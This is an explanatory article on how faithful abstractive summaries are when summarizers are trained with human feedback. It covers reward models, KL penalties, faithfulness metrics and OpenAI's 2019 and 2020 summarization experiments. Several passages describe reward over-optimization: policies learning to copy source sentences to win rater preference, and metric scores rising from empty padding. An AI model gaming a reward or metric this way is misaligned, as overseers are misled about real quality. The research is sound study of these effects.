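# Faithfulness of summaries produced by models trained with human feedback

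## What a faithful summary is and how human preferences train a summarizer

Automatic summarization turns a long text, the source, into a short one that conveys its main content. An extractive summarizer copies sentences from the source. An abstractive summarizer rewords and combines them, which usually reads better but gives the summarizer more opportunities to make errors. Since 2019, researchers have trained abstractive summarizers on human preferences. People compare summaries of the same source, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The summarizer then learns to write summaries that the second model scores highly. This training does not necessarily keep summaries closer to their sources, because people can prefer a summary without checking it against the source.

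### Faithfulness, truth and coverage

A summary is faithful if the source supports every statement in it, outright or by plain implication. Many papers use "factual consistency" for the same property. Take an invented source:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close the swimming pool on Harlow Street. Repairs would have cost £2 million. The library next door will stay open.

Here are three possible summaries:

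- "The council has voted to close the Harlow Street pool, where repairs would have cost £2 million." This is faithful.
- "The council has voted to close the Harlow Street pool, which opened in 1968." The source neither gives nor implies an opening date, so the date is unsupported content.
- "The council has voted to close the Harlow Street library." This is a contradiction. The library stays open, and the summary has swapped it for the pool.

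Faithfulness is judged against the source, not against what is true in the world. The summary that says the pool opened in 1968 is unfaithful even if the date is correct. A summary that repeats the source's repair estimate of £2 million is faithful, even if the real estimate was £3 million. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of difficult summaries with expert labels, gives a starker example, in which "water is odorless" is an error because the source states that water has a smell.

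Researchers disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that additions are acceptable when they are correct and improve the summary. FaithBench has a "benign" label for additions that common knowledge supports, and a "questionable" label for cases where readers could reasonably disagree. On FaithBench's hard articles, 49% of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, contained a clearly unwanted error. The figure rises to 84% when questionable and benign additions are counted too.

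The usual technical terms also come from Maynez and colleagues. An intrinsic error misrepresents material that is in the source, and an extrinsic error adds material that is not. The library closure is an intrinsic error, and the 1968 date is an extrinsic one. In one of their examples, a system wrongly combined details that were all in the article, writing "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" when Khan appeared only as a likely candidate for mayor.

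Coverage, the amount of the source's important information that a summary contains, is separate from faithfulness and tends to conflict with it. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, a one-sentence summary is faithful 95% of the time and a four-sentence summary only about 81% of the time. *TrueBrief* (2026), a study of small language models, found that faithfulness scores fell as responses grew longer. Very short summaries scored well on faithfulness but contained little information, so the study's main score averages faithfulness with completeness.

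### Reference summaries and what imitation teaches

Before human feedback, the standard way to train a summarizer was imitation. A dataset pairs each source with a reference summary written by a person, and the model learns to reproduce the summary. Research on this subject often uses three such datasets.

| Dataset | Source | Reference summary | Average words, source and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
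| CNN/Daily Mail | News articles from the two outlets | Bullet-point highlights from the same web page | CNN 761 and 46; Daily Mail 653 and 55 |
| XSum | BBC articles without their opening sentence | The opening sentence | 431 and 23 |
| TL;DR | Reddit posts | The poster's own short version | 313 and 31 |

The lengths come from Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, the paper that introduced XSum, and for TL;DR from Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. (TL;DR stands for "too long; didn't read".)

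The datasets differ most in how well copying works. In XSum, 83% of the two-word sequences in the references do not occur in the article, compared with about 54% for CNN and for Daily Mail. Copying an article's first few sentences is therefore a weak method on XSum but a strong one on CNN/Daily Mail, where OpenAI's raters preferred it to the references. Copying is also less likely to introduce errors. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on measuring faithfulness through question answering, found the near-extractive output of models trained on CNN/Daily Mail much more faithful than the abstractive output of models trained on XSum. Human judges agreed with each other less about the XSum summaries, which suggests that errors in reworded text are harder to catch.

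A further problem with XSum is that its summaries often contain facts missing from the source. Narayan and colleagues built the dataset by removing each article's opening sentence and using it as the summary. Journalists often put a name, place or date in that sentence and don't repeat it later.

Maynez and colleagues measured how often summaries of 500 XSum articles were unfaithful, using the reference and the output of four systems for each article. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported span in each of the 2,500 summaries, and a summary counted as unfaithful only if all three had marked at least one word in it. By that fairly lenient rule, 73% to 79% of the systems' summaries and 76.9% of the references were unfaithful.

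Most errors were extrinsic in both the journalists' reference summaries and the systems' summaries. Extrinsic errors appeared in 73% of the references and in 63% to 72% of the system summaries. Maynez and colleagues presumed the journalists' additions were correct and did not check them. They checked the systems' additions using Wikipedia and Google Search and found that over 90% were wrong. The systems had learned from the journalists to add information but lacked the journalists' knowledge.

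Supervised fine-tuning leads a summarizer to guess details missing from the article because it trains the model to give the reference summary as high a probability as possible, word by word. When the reference contains a place name that the article does not, the model can raise that probability only by guessing the name from hints in the article. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) includes two generated summaries with such guesses. One correctly placed an injured chameleon in a "Cardiff park", although the article mentioned only Marl Park. The other placed a siege in Sydney at "the Waverley cafe", which was a made-up name.

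Two experiments support the explanation. Cao and colleagues split XSum's training set into about 50,000 examples whose references contained only names found in the article and about 150,000 whose references contained others. They then trained models on different mixtures. As the share of bad examples rose, the models produced fewer correct names, while their ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the reference, went up. (A classifier of their own, not human readers, judged the names.)

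The other experiment required no training. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 for one-sentence summaries of XSum articles, and human raters judged 97% faithful. With five XSum references in the prompt as examples, the figure dropped to 77%, though the summaries became more coherent. On CNN/Daily Mail, adding five of that dataset's references made almost no difference (99% to 98%). The same raters judged 84% of the CNN/Daily Mail references faithful and 37% of the XSum ones. The 37% is higher than the 23% implied by Maynez and colleagues' count, presumably because the annotators and rules differed, but most XSum references are unfaithful by either count.

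These references are flawed because of how people collected them, not because people can't summarize accurately. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) compared references scraped from the web with summaries that people wrote carefully for a benchmark, and found the carefully written ones significantly more accurate.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give another reason to move beyond imitation. Likelihood training does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym, since both depart from the reference. Their alternative, developed at OpenAI on the TL;DR data, has four steps.

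Training begins with imitation. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained language model on the reference summaries to produce the supervised baseline. This model generates many of the first summaries that people judge, and its weights are the starting point for both the reward model and the policy, which is the model that will generate the final summaries.

Next, the researchers gather summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the supervised baseline and the references. They show these summaries in pairs to a paid human rater, who picks the better one in each pair.

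The comparisons then train a reward model. This is a copy of the supervised baseline with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a source x and a summary y. For each comparison, training reduces the loss

loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the difference between two summaries' rewards, it gives the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the first summary to the second. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. The higher-scoring summary has about a 62% chance of being preferred when the gap is 0.5, and about 88% when the gap is 2. At a gap of 0.5, the loss is 0.47 if the rater chose the higher-scoring summary and 0.97 if the rater chose the other. Adding ten points to every reward would change nothing, because only the differences matter, so Stiennon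 and colleagues shifted the scale to give the reference summaries an average reward of zero.

Last comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The full reward has a second term:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the summary, and π_start(y|x) is the probability under the supervised baseline it started from. Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the baseline to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with an illustrative β of 0.05, the summary loses 0.15 points of reward. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy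 from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and keeps its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Without a constraint like this, the policy can go on raising its score after people have stopped seeing any improvement, a failure that researchers call over-optimization.

Neither formula contains a term for faithfulness. The reward model has no list of facts and no separate checking step, and it learns what makes a summary good only from the raters' choices. Suppose raters compare a plain faithful summary with a fuller one that contains an invented detail, and they pick the fuller one 62 times in 100. The loss is then smallest when the reward model scores the fuller summary about 0.5 higher, and reinforcement learning will push the policy toward such summaries.

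Preference training also loses some information about faithfulness. A comparison records only which summary was better, so a pair in which both summaries contain invented details looks the same in the data as a pair in which neither does. The reward is a single number for the whole summary, so it doesn't show which words were wrong. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model trained on reference summaries, which can preserve any tendency to invent details that the model learned from them.

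When a model trained with human feedback still makes things up, the first thing to examine is how the raters judged its summaries. They may have had no practical way to check the source, they may have been able to check but not done so, or they may have seen the error but cared more about something else, such as coverage. More time or help with checking would address the first two problems but do little for the third.

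### How researchers measure faithfulness

The most direct way to check faithfulness is to have people look for each of a summary's claims in the source. This is slow, and even experts miss errors. FaithBench used 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, and software that highlighted the source passages most similar to each claim. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, some groups agreed no better than chance. They reached reasonable agreement only after discussing their differences.

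Many benchmarks collect a single label for the whole summary. By the strict definition, one unsupported sentence should make that label "unfaithful". Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people apply this rule. They had five language models label every sentence in four benchmarks, then combined the sentence labels by taking either the worst or the average. On two benchmarks the human labels correlated better with the average for all five models, and on the other two they did so for three of the five. A reviewer then checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had labeled faithful, and confirmed 61 as real errors. The sample is small and the sentence labels came from imperfect models, but people seem to accept a summary that is mostly right, and a rater who compares two whole summaries is making an even looser judgment.

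Automatic consistency metrics are much cheaper than human evaluation. Most of the good ones build on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one passage implies another. Maynez and colleagues found that an entailment score had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with at most 0.20 for ROUGE. They also noted that a summary can get a top entailment score by copying the source's first sentence, since a source always entails that sentence.

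*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how AlignScore, a widely used metric of this family, works. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the summary into sentences. A trained model scores every sentence against every chunk, and the final score is the average of each sentence's best score. Three sentences with best scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 therefore average 0.65, so AlignScore does by design the averaging that Zhang, Feng and Zhou found in people. Small changes can also produce misleading scores. The score stayed at 0.97 when Wang and colleagues changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze", but fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when they changed "2,000 ft" to "2000 ft".

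*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared faithfulness metrics by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries. Random guessing scores 50%. The larger version of AlignScore reached 73% on summaries from older systems and 50.3% on FaithBench. Scoring claim by claim raised the FaithBench figure to 62.8%. FaithBench is a hard test because its makers chose articles on which automatic detectors disagreed, so the 50.3% does not measure AlignScore's accuracy on ordinary summaries. The best general language models in the comparison, GPT-4o and o3-mini, averaged below 78% over four datasets when simply asked to judge faithfulness. Given human annotations of other summaries of the same article, o3-mini reached 84% on FaithBench. Much stronger models have appeared since.

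Long sources make faithfulness metrics less reliable. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers in ways meant to preserve their meaning. The rewriting changed the scores from all six metrics they tested, and AlignScore was among the least reliable. GPT-4o did the rewriting, without human checks, so some of the score changes may reflect real changes of meaning. Scores also depended on the amount of context. For the same legal summaries, AlignScore averaged 0.36 when it compared each sentence with single sentences from the source, and 0.64 when it also had the two sentences on either side.

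Scores from automatic metrics can also rise when a summary has not become more accurate. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) reports that adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to summaries raised several metrics, including AlignScore, by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as when a person corrected a real error. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, hardly reacted to the padding but wrongly relied on its own knowledge. When sources were altered to contain false claims, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with accurate sources.

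These problems affect any comparison of models before and after feedback training, because the training can change length, wording and the amount of copying along with faithfulness. The comparison should also hold fixed how the model chooses its words. Ye and colleagues, who consider any single metric unreliable and use several together as a training signal, report that the same summarizer on XSum had an average AlignScore of 62 out of 100 when it searched for its most probable summary, and 19 when it picked words at random in proportion to their probability.

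## The 2019 experiment: accuracy through copying

A year before the TL;DR procedure described above, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tried an earlier version of it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They found that human feedback could make summaries much more accurate, but their model achieved this by copying whole sentences from the source. When a model still used its own words, feedback made little measurable difference to accuracy.

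### The model, the raters and the instructions

The experiment used GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues trained their main models with human feedback, without using any reference summaries. They gave GPT-2 a CNN/Daily Mail article or a Reddit post, added "TL;DR:", and treated the text it wrote next as the summary. For comparison, they also trained models to imitate reference summaries before training them with feedback.

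Raters saw four summaries of the same source and picked the best. Most of a rater's effort goes into reading the source, so four options get more out of each reading than two. The reward model's loss is the two-way formula extended to four summaries:

loss = −log( exp r(x, chosen) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) + exp r(x, y₃) + exp r(x, y₄)] )

If all four summaries have the same reward, each has a predicted 25% chance of being the rater's choice. If one summary's reward is a point higher than the others', its predicted chance is about 48%. The main model for each dataset learned from 60,000 of these choices. The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but raters' scores drifted as the model changed.

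Raters worked while the training ran. As the policy wrote 2 million practice summaries, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times so that it kept learning from the policy's latest output. The raters therefore had to respond quickly, and according to OpenAI's post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they typically returned a choice about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the summaries. They were mostly freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and they learned the task from written instructions and about 100 of the researchers' own comparisons.

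The raters' instructions were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. For Reddit posts, the only fault listed was including information that doesn't appear in the text. The news version also listed quotations that don't appear verbatim in the article. Ziegler and colleagues write that they also told raters to penalize redundancy, but the instructions they printed don't include this. Because neither version mentioned copying, raters had no written reason to reject a summary lifted from the source, though they had a clear one to reject unsupported content.

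### How much the models copied, and how accurate they were

The researchers checked 30 summaries per model on each dataset for faithfulness, which they called accuracy. The table combines their counts with the share of summary sentences that each model copied whole. The ranges are 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which suit small samples.

| Model | TL;DR: sentences copied | TL;DR: accurate | CNN/Daily Mail: sentences copied | CNN/Daily Mail: accurate |
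|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 4% | 6 of 30 (10–37%) | 8% | 6 of 30 (10–37%) |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 8 of 30 (14–44%) | 16% | 19 of 30 (46–78%) |
| Imitation, then feedback | 6% | 11 of 30 (22–54%) | 30% | 20 of 30 (49–81%) |
| Feedback only | 71% | 26 of 30 (70–95%) | 98% | 29 of 30 (83–99%) |

Ziegler and colleagues called the feedback-only models "smart copiers" because they varied which sentences they copied. The news model opened its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with a label such as "Winner:". Untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so feedback may not be the reason the news model did.

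The feedback-only model was more accurate than the supervised baseline by 36 to 75 percentage points on TL;DR and by 13 to 51 points on CNN/Daily Mail, a gain too large to be due to sampling error. A sentence copied whole usually stays true to its source, although it can mislead without its context.

To see whether feedback taught GPT-2 to paraphrase accurately, the better comparison is between the supervised baseline and the model that had imitation followed by feedback. Both mostly used their own wording. Feedback raised the number of accurate summaries from 8 to 11 on TL;DR and from 19 to 20 on CNN/Daily Mail. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 32 on TL;DR, and from a loss of 20 to a gain of 26 on CNN/Daily Mail. Pooling the two datasets doesn't settle it either: 27 accurate summaries out of 60 became 31, with an interval from −11 to +24 points.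 If the rise from 27% to 37% on TL;DR were real, a study would need roughly 340 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. (These calculations treat the samples as independent. If every model summarized the same 30 sources, item-by-item results could narrow the intervals somewhat.)

The data are compatible with feedback having no effect on the accuracy of paraphrases, and also with a useful improvement. On CNN/Daily Mail, whole-sentence copying nearly doubled between these two models, which could by itself account for one additional accurate summary. The remaining errors were often contradictions. The models swapped names or merged several sentences into a claim that none of them supported. The researchers were uneasy about publishing judgments of their own models, and the paper includes their own quality ratings only for this accuracy check.

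It is unclear why supervised training before the human feedback stage reduced copying so much. On TL;DR, untuned GPT-2 and the supervised baseline copied whole sentences about equally rarely. After training on 60,000 human choices, the rate was 71% for the model that started from untuned GPT-2 and 6% for the one that started from the supervised baseline.

### Why raters chose copied text

Ziegler and colleagues also had raters compare the finished systems, with three people voting on each of 1,024 test items. The percentages below show how often the feedback-only model won.

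| Opponent | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation, then feedback | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

On both datasets, copying the first three sentences of the source text, which takes no training, beat the model trained on 60,000 human choices. Copying also beat the reference summaries, by 97% to 3% on TL;DR and 89% to 11% on CNN/Daily Mail.

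The researchers offered two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied, and its copied summaries were accurate. Raters looking for errors would have picked those summaries, and reinforcement learning would then have made copying more common. This fits the tuned model's wins over the supervised baseline, which was usually inaccurate on TL;DR, but it doesn't easily explain the wins over the reference summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message.

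The other explanation is that raters used copying as a quick check, since matching a copied sentence to the source is faster than verifying a paraphrase. OpenAI described the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it." Quality control would have had trouble catching this. Scale AI mixed in test items with known answers, but these came from untuned GPT-2, which rarely copied whole sentences, so they provided little evidence of how raters treated copied text. Once training had changed the policy's style, raters could also, in principle, tell the test items from the real ones.

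Agreement rates give the quick-check explanation some indirect support. On TL;DR, two raters picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time and two researchers did so 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. A researcher and a rater agreed 38% of the time. (The paper's text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and raters, but its table assigns that figure to pairs of raters.) If the raters had applied the researchers' standard less carefully, they should have agreed with researchers more often than with each other. That happened in another task from the same experiment, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, where the rates were 38% between raters, 44% between a researcher and a rater, and 62% between researchers. On TL;DR, raters agreed with each other more often than with researchers, which suggests that they had a standard of their own.

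That inference is weak because the 38% figure has a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The summaries in this check also came from untuned GPT-2, so the disagreements can't have been mainly about whole copied sentences.

Stiennon and colleagues produced better evidence the following year, after redesigning the rating procedure and training their raters closely. On CNN/Daily Mail, these raters still preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, scoring them 6.23 against 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Much of the difference came from length, and at equal length the estimated scores were 5.68 and 5.54. The researchers then reviewed 143 judgments, including 20 in which the rater had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. In 13 of those 20, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. They concluded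 that the raters had been reasonable, which suggests that a preference for copied text over the references in news isn't necessarily due to careless rating.

The TL;DR result looks more like a shortcut. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts with their trained raters, whereas it had a 97% win rate in 2019. But they had also filtered the dataset for quality and length. The 2019 references included "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and almost any three sentences from the post it summarized would be more informative. Length may also have mattered, since the 2019 raters saw model summaries of 55 to 75 tokens, longer than a typical TL;DR reference.

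Choosing the summary that copies more is a reasonable rule when the alternatives are bad paraphrases. Stiennon and colleagues looked at pairs of TL;DR summaries from a small supervised model and found that researchers chose the one with more copying 62% of the time and raters chose it 58% of the time. For pairs from their larger feedback-trained model, raters chose it only 53% of the time, close to chance. This may mean that copying stops being a useful sign of quality once a model paraphrases well.

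Both explanations are probably partly right, but we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. The 2019 raters probably could have checked summaries against the sources, which were at most 500 tokens long and took only a few minutes to read. If many raters checked for copying and little else, their choices would have strongly favored copied sentences but only weakly distinguished accurate paraphrases from inaccurate ones. A reward model trained on such choices would do little to improve the accuracy of a model that paraphrases. The small changes from 8 to 11 and from 19 to 20 are consistent with this, but they could also have several other causes, including the 774-million-parameter model's limited ability to paraphrase.

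Accuracy also seems to have depended on raters seeing the policy's current output. In an offline version of the experiment, raters made all 60,000 choices between summaries by untuned GPT-2, so the reward model was never trained on the policy's output as it changed. Ziegler and colleagues describe the resulting TL;DR summaries as often inaccurate but give no count. Raters preferred the online model to the offline one 64% of the time on TL;DR and 65% on CNN/Daily Mail. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR, which doesn't match its table.) These win rates are noisy, since on TL;DR the model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

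The researchers blamed the quality of their data. To pick the best summary, a rater may have to weigh an invented detail in one against a missing point in another, and even the researchers did this inconsistently. They suggested asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction instead. Two people may disagree about which problem is worse but agree that both are real. Their answers would also show which statements are unsupported.

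### Separating better paraphrasing from more copying

The 2019 experiment is an extreme case of a general problem with measuring faithfulness. Copied text is rarely unfaithful, as *FEQA* also found, so any method that makes a summarizer copy more can raise its faithfulness score without improving its paraphrasing.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed a control for this. They measured extractiveness as the percentage of a summary's words that also occur in the source. They call this "coverage", though it doesn't measure whether a summary covers the important points. They sorted a dataset's training examples into four groups by the extractiveness of the reference summary and trained a separate copy of BART on each group, with no special training for faithfulness. Plotting the four models' faithfulness against their extractiveness gives a curve that shows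 how faithful a system can be by copying more. A method improves what they call "effective faithfulness" only if it lands above the curve.

On Gigaword, a dataset in which the model writes a headline from a news article's first sentence, the most abstractive control model took 50% of its words from the source, and human judges rated it 72% faithful. The most extractive control model took 87% of its words from the source and was rated 89% faithful. The next table compares four other systems with the control models. Values in the control column are straight-line interpolations between the nearest control models.

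| System (Gigaword) | Words found in source | Judged faithful | Control at same extractiveness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation drops training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, since these often contain unsupported content. DAE-based training ignores the words in a reference that an automatic checker marks as unsupported. Both methods appeared to improve on ordinary training, but neither beat the control on Gigaword, and only DAE-based training beat it on WikiHow, a set of how-to articles.

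The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes one summary from each of the four control models and returns the most abstractive one that a trained classifier labels faithful. Its summaries were more abstractive than ordinary BART's and slightly more faithful. When human judgments replaced the classifier, the chosen summaries were 98% faithful, with only 64% of their words from the source. That faithfulness score is inflated because the same judgments were used to choose the summaries and to grade them. Still, the candidates usually included a faithful rewording, and the difficulty was in identifying it.

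Ladhak and colleagues conclude that earlier methods gained faithfulness mainly by becoming more extractive. Their Gigaword figures don't support this, because the curve is nearly flat in the relevant range. Moving from 76% to 80% extractiveness should add only about 0.6 points of faithfulness, while loss truncation added 3.8. The figures do show that a plain model trained on more extractive references would have done as well. With 200 articles per system, differences of two or three points are within sampling error, including the selector's advantage. The control also has a weakness. A reference word missing from the source may be a fair paraphrase or an invention, so the most abstractive training group probably contains the most unsupported content.

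A natural control for the 2019 experiment is the article's first three sentences, which are entirely copied and need no feedback. The feedback-only news model copied 98% of its sentences and was accurate 29 times out of 30, so it could hardly be more faithful than this control, and raters liked it less than the control. The same caution applies to rewards that measure consistency directly, since these can also increase copying.

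Several later papers report faithfulness and abstraction together. *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) tested a method that estimates, while choosing each word, how faithful the finished summary will be. On 200 XSum articles, human-rated faithfulness was 30% higher than with ordinary search, and an abstractiveness score was 7% lower. These percentages are on different scales, so their ratio doesn't show whether the method beats copying. *BLooP* (2026) openly trades abstraction for faithfulness. It steers a language model toward word pairs from the source, and reports higher faithfulness with no loss of readability. On CNN/Daily Mail, the model reproduced 1.5% of the references' novel word pairs, down from 3.5%.

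There is also evidence that the trade-off is not fixed. In *Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (2023), the proposed model's faithfulness rose as its summaries became more abstractive, whereas faithfulness fell as usual with loss truncation, although it was measured with an automatic metric. *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?* (2023) tried to exploit the link between copying and faithfulness scores by training summarizers of scientific papers to favor extractive summaries over abstractive ones. The faithfulness metrics rose by 0.131, about the same as the average of 0.133 across all the ways of choosing training pairs. People also don't always like text that stays close to its source. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) reviews audits of deployed systems that answer questions with citations. In these audits, answers closer to the cited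 pages had more precise citations, but users found answers with more precise citations less useful.

The trade-off between abstractiveness and faithfulness seems to weaken in stronger models. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) collected human judgments of 2,025 summaries by nine models, on texts chosen because they tend to cause errors. The correlation between the two was −0.24 for small fine-tuned models and −0.14 for open language models. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 it was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. Part of the reason may be that these three were already 96% to 97% faithful, which leaves little variation to measure. The groups also differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison can't show whether human feedback played a role.

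## The 2020 experiment: trained raters and more abstractive summaries

In 2019, OpenAI's researchers found that raters judged summaries by a different standard than the researchers did. The following year, Stiennon and colleagues rebuilt the rating process and used the new comparisons to train models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters scored these models' summaries as more accurate than those of the supervised baselines, and the larger model also copied slightly less from the source. But coverage improved more than accuracy, and the instructions for the training comparisons prioritized a summary's overall gist over its accuracy.

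### A slower rating process

Stiennon and colleagues sent raters large batches of comparisons and retrained the reward model on everything gathered so far, whereas in 2019 raters had responded while the training ran. This removed the time pressure, but raters spent less of their time on output from the model being trained. About 44% of the training comparisons listed in the paper include a reference summary, and only about 23% include a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning.

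According to OpenAI, about 80 contractors rated the summaries and were paid by the hour. They came from the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling companies Scale AI and Lionbridge. Each started with paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who agreed with them often enough and worked fast enough. After that, the researchers answered raters' questions in a chat room, held occasional video calls about disagreements and dismissed the weakest performers. To track quality, they drew 10% to 20% of each rater's comparisons from a pool that other raters also judged.

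Before comparing two summaries, raters read each one without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. Stiennon and colleagues called this a "naive interpretation". One example in the data that Stiennon and colleagues released is about a car crash. The poster believed that the other driver had been speeding, and the impact pushed the poster's car two or three meters across the road. A feedback-trained model condensed this to "car accident caused me 2-3m damage to my car", then added "driving way faster than usual" without making clear who was driving. The rater's note asked whether fast driving had caused the accident. The rater chose the reference summary, giving it 8 on a scale where 9 meant it was definitely better, even though the note on the reference was "Unclear what happened." (Raters could edit these notes after reading the post.)

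Writing down an interpretation first should help a rater notice when a summary's wording is misleading. It probably helps less with an invented detail that is clearly stated, because the rater still has to check the post for it. Stiennon and colleagues found the step useful for exposing ambiguity, but they don't report whether it helped raters catch more factual errors.

Raters could realistically check the whole source, since the researchers had removed posts longer than 512 tokens. It is less clear how long they spent on it. According to the paper, the training set took thousands of hours of rater time. If the total was 3,000 hours, raters had on average just under three minutes per comparison to interpret two summaries, read the post and choose.

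The nine-point scale recorded how confident raters were. In a sample of 5,000 released comparisons, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023, *DecipherPref*) found that raters considered one summary "definitely" better in 30% and only "possibly" better in 26%. The reward model's loss doesn't depend on confidence, so a rater who was certain because one summary was largely made up contributed the same training signal as a rater who was almost indifferent. The 2020 researchers did use confidence when choosing between reward models, by testing them only on each rater's more confident choices.

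### How often raters agreed with the researchers

The paper's main quality check is agreement, the share of comparisons in which two people prefer the same summary. Chance agreement would be 50%.

| Summaries compared | Rater and researcher | Two raters | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the 1.3B supervised baseline | 77% | 69% | 73% |
| All training comparisons | 73% | 72% | not reported |
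| Final tests against references | 73% | 73% | not reported |
| Pairs from the 6.7B feedback-trained model | not reported | 60% | not reported |

The 2019 figures aren't directly comparable, because those raters chose among four summaries, so chance agreement was 25%. If both years are roughly adjusted by rescaling so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, agreement between raters and researchers rises from 17 to 54, while agreement among researchers hardly changes (48 in 2019 and 46 in 2020). The 2020 figures also leave out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which raises them a little. Even so, the increase is large enough to suggest that the training worked and that raters had adopted something close to the researchers' standard.

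The first row of the table also supports this. Raters agreed with researchers more often than with each other (77% against 69%), as expected if they shared the researchers' standard. On TL;DR in 2019, raters agreed with each other more often than with researchers. The two rates were about equal across all the 2020 training comparisons, so the evidence there is weaker.

The 77% figure applies only to summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, which the researchers had rated most often. On pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model, two raters agreed 60% of the time, with a standard error of 6 points. Those summaries were better and more alike, which made it harder to choose between them. To keep improving the model, raters would have had to notice subtle factual differences between these summaries.

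Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the project usually paid for only one judgment per comparison to collect more comparisons. When researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement with each other rose to about 95%. Many of the original disagreements probably arose because one person had overlooked something or weighed it differently.

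Agreement also doesn't measure faithfulness, because two people can prefer the same summary overall even if both missed the same swapped detail.

### Accuracy in the two sets of instructions

Stiennon and colleagues wrote separate instructions for the comparisons that trained the reward model and for scoring finished models, and the two sets treated accuracy quite differently.

| | Training comparisons | Scoring finished models |
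|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the better of two summaries | Score one summary from 1 to 7 on four qualities |
| Question about accuracy | "does the summary contain the same information as the longer post?" | "does the factual information in the summary accurately match the post?" |
| Place of accuracy | Third of six criteria | Has its own score |
| Penalty for unsupported content | None specified | Accuracy score of 5 at most |

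The six criteria for comparing summaries were, in order, essence (how well the summary represented the post), clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers told raters that criteria higher on the list generally mattered more, but that there were no fixed rules for trading one against another and they would learn how to weigh them through practice and feedback.

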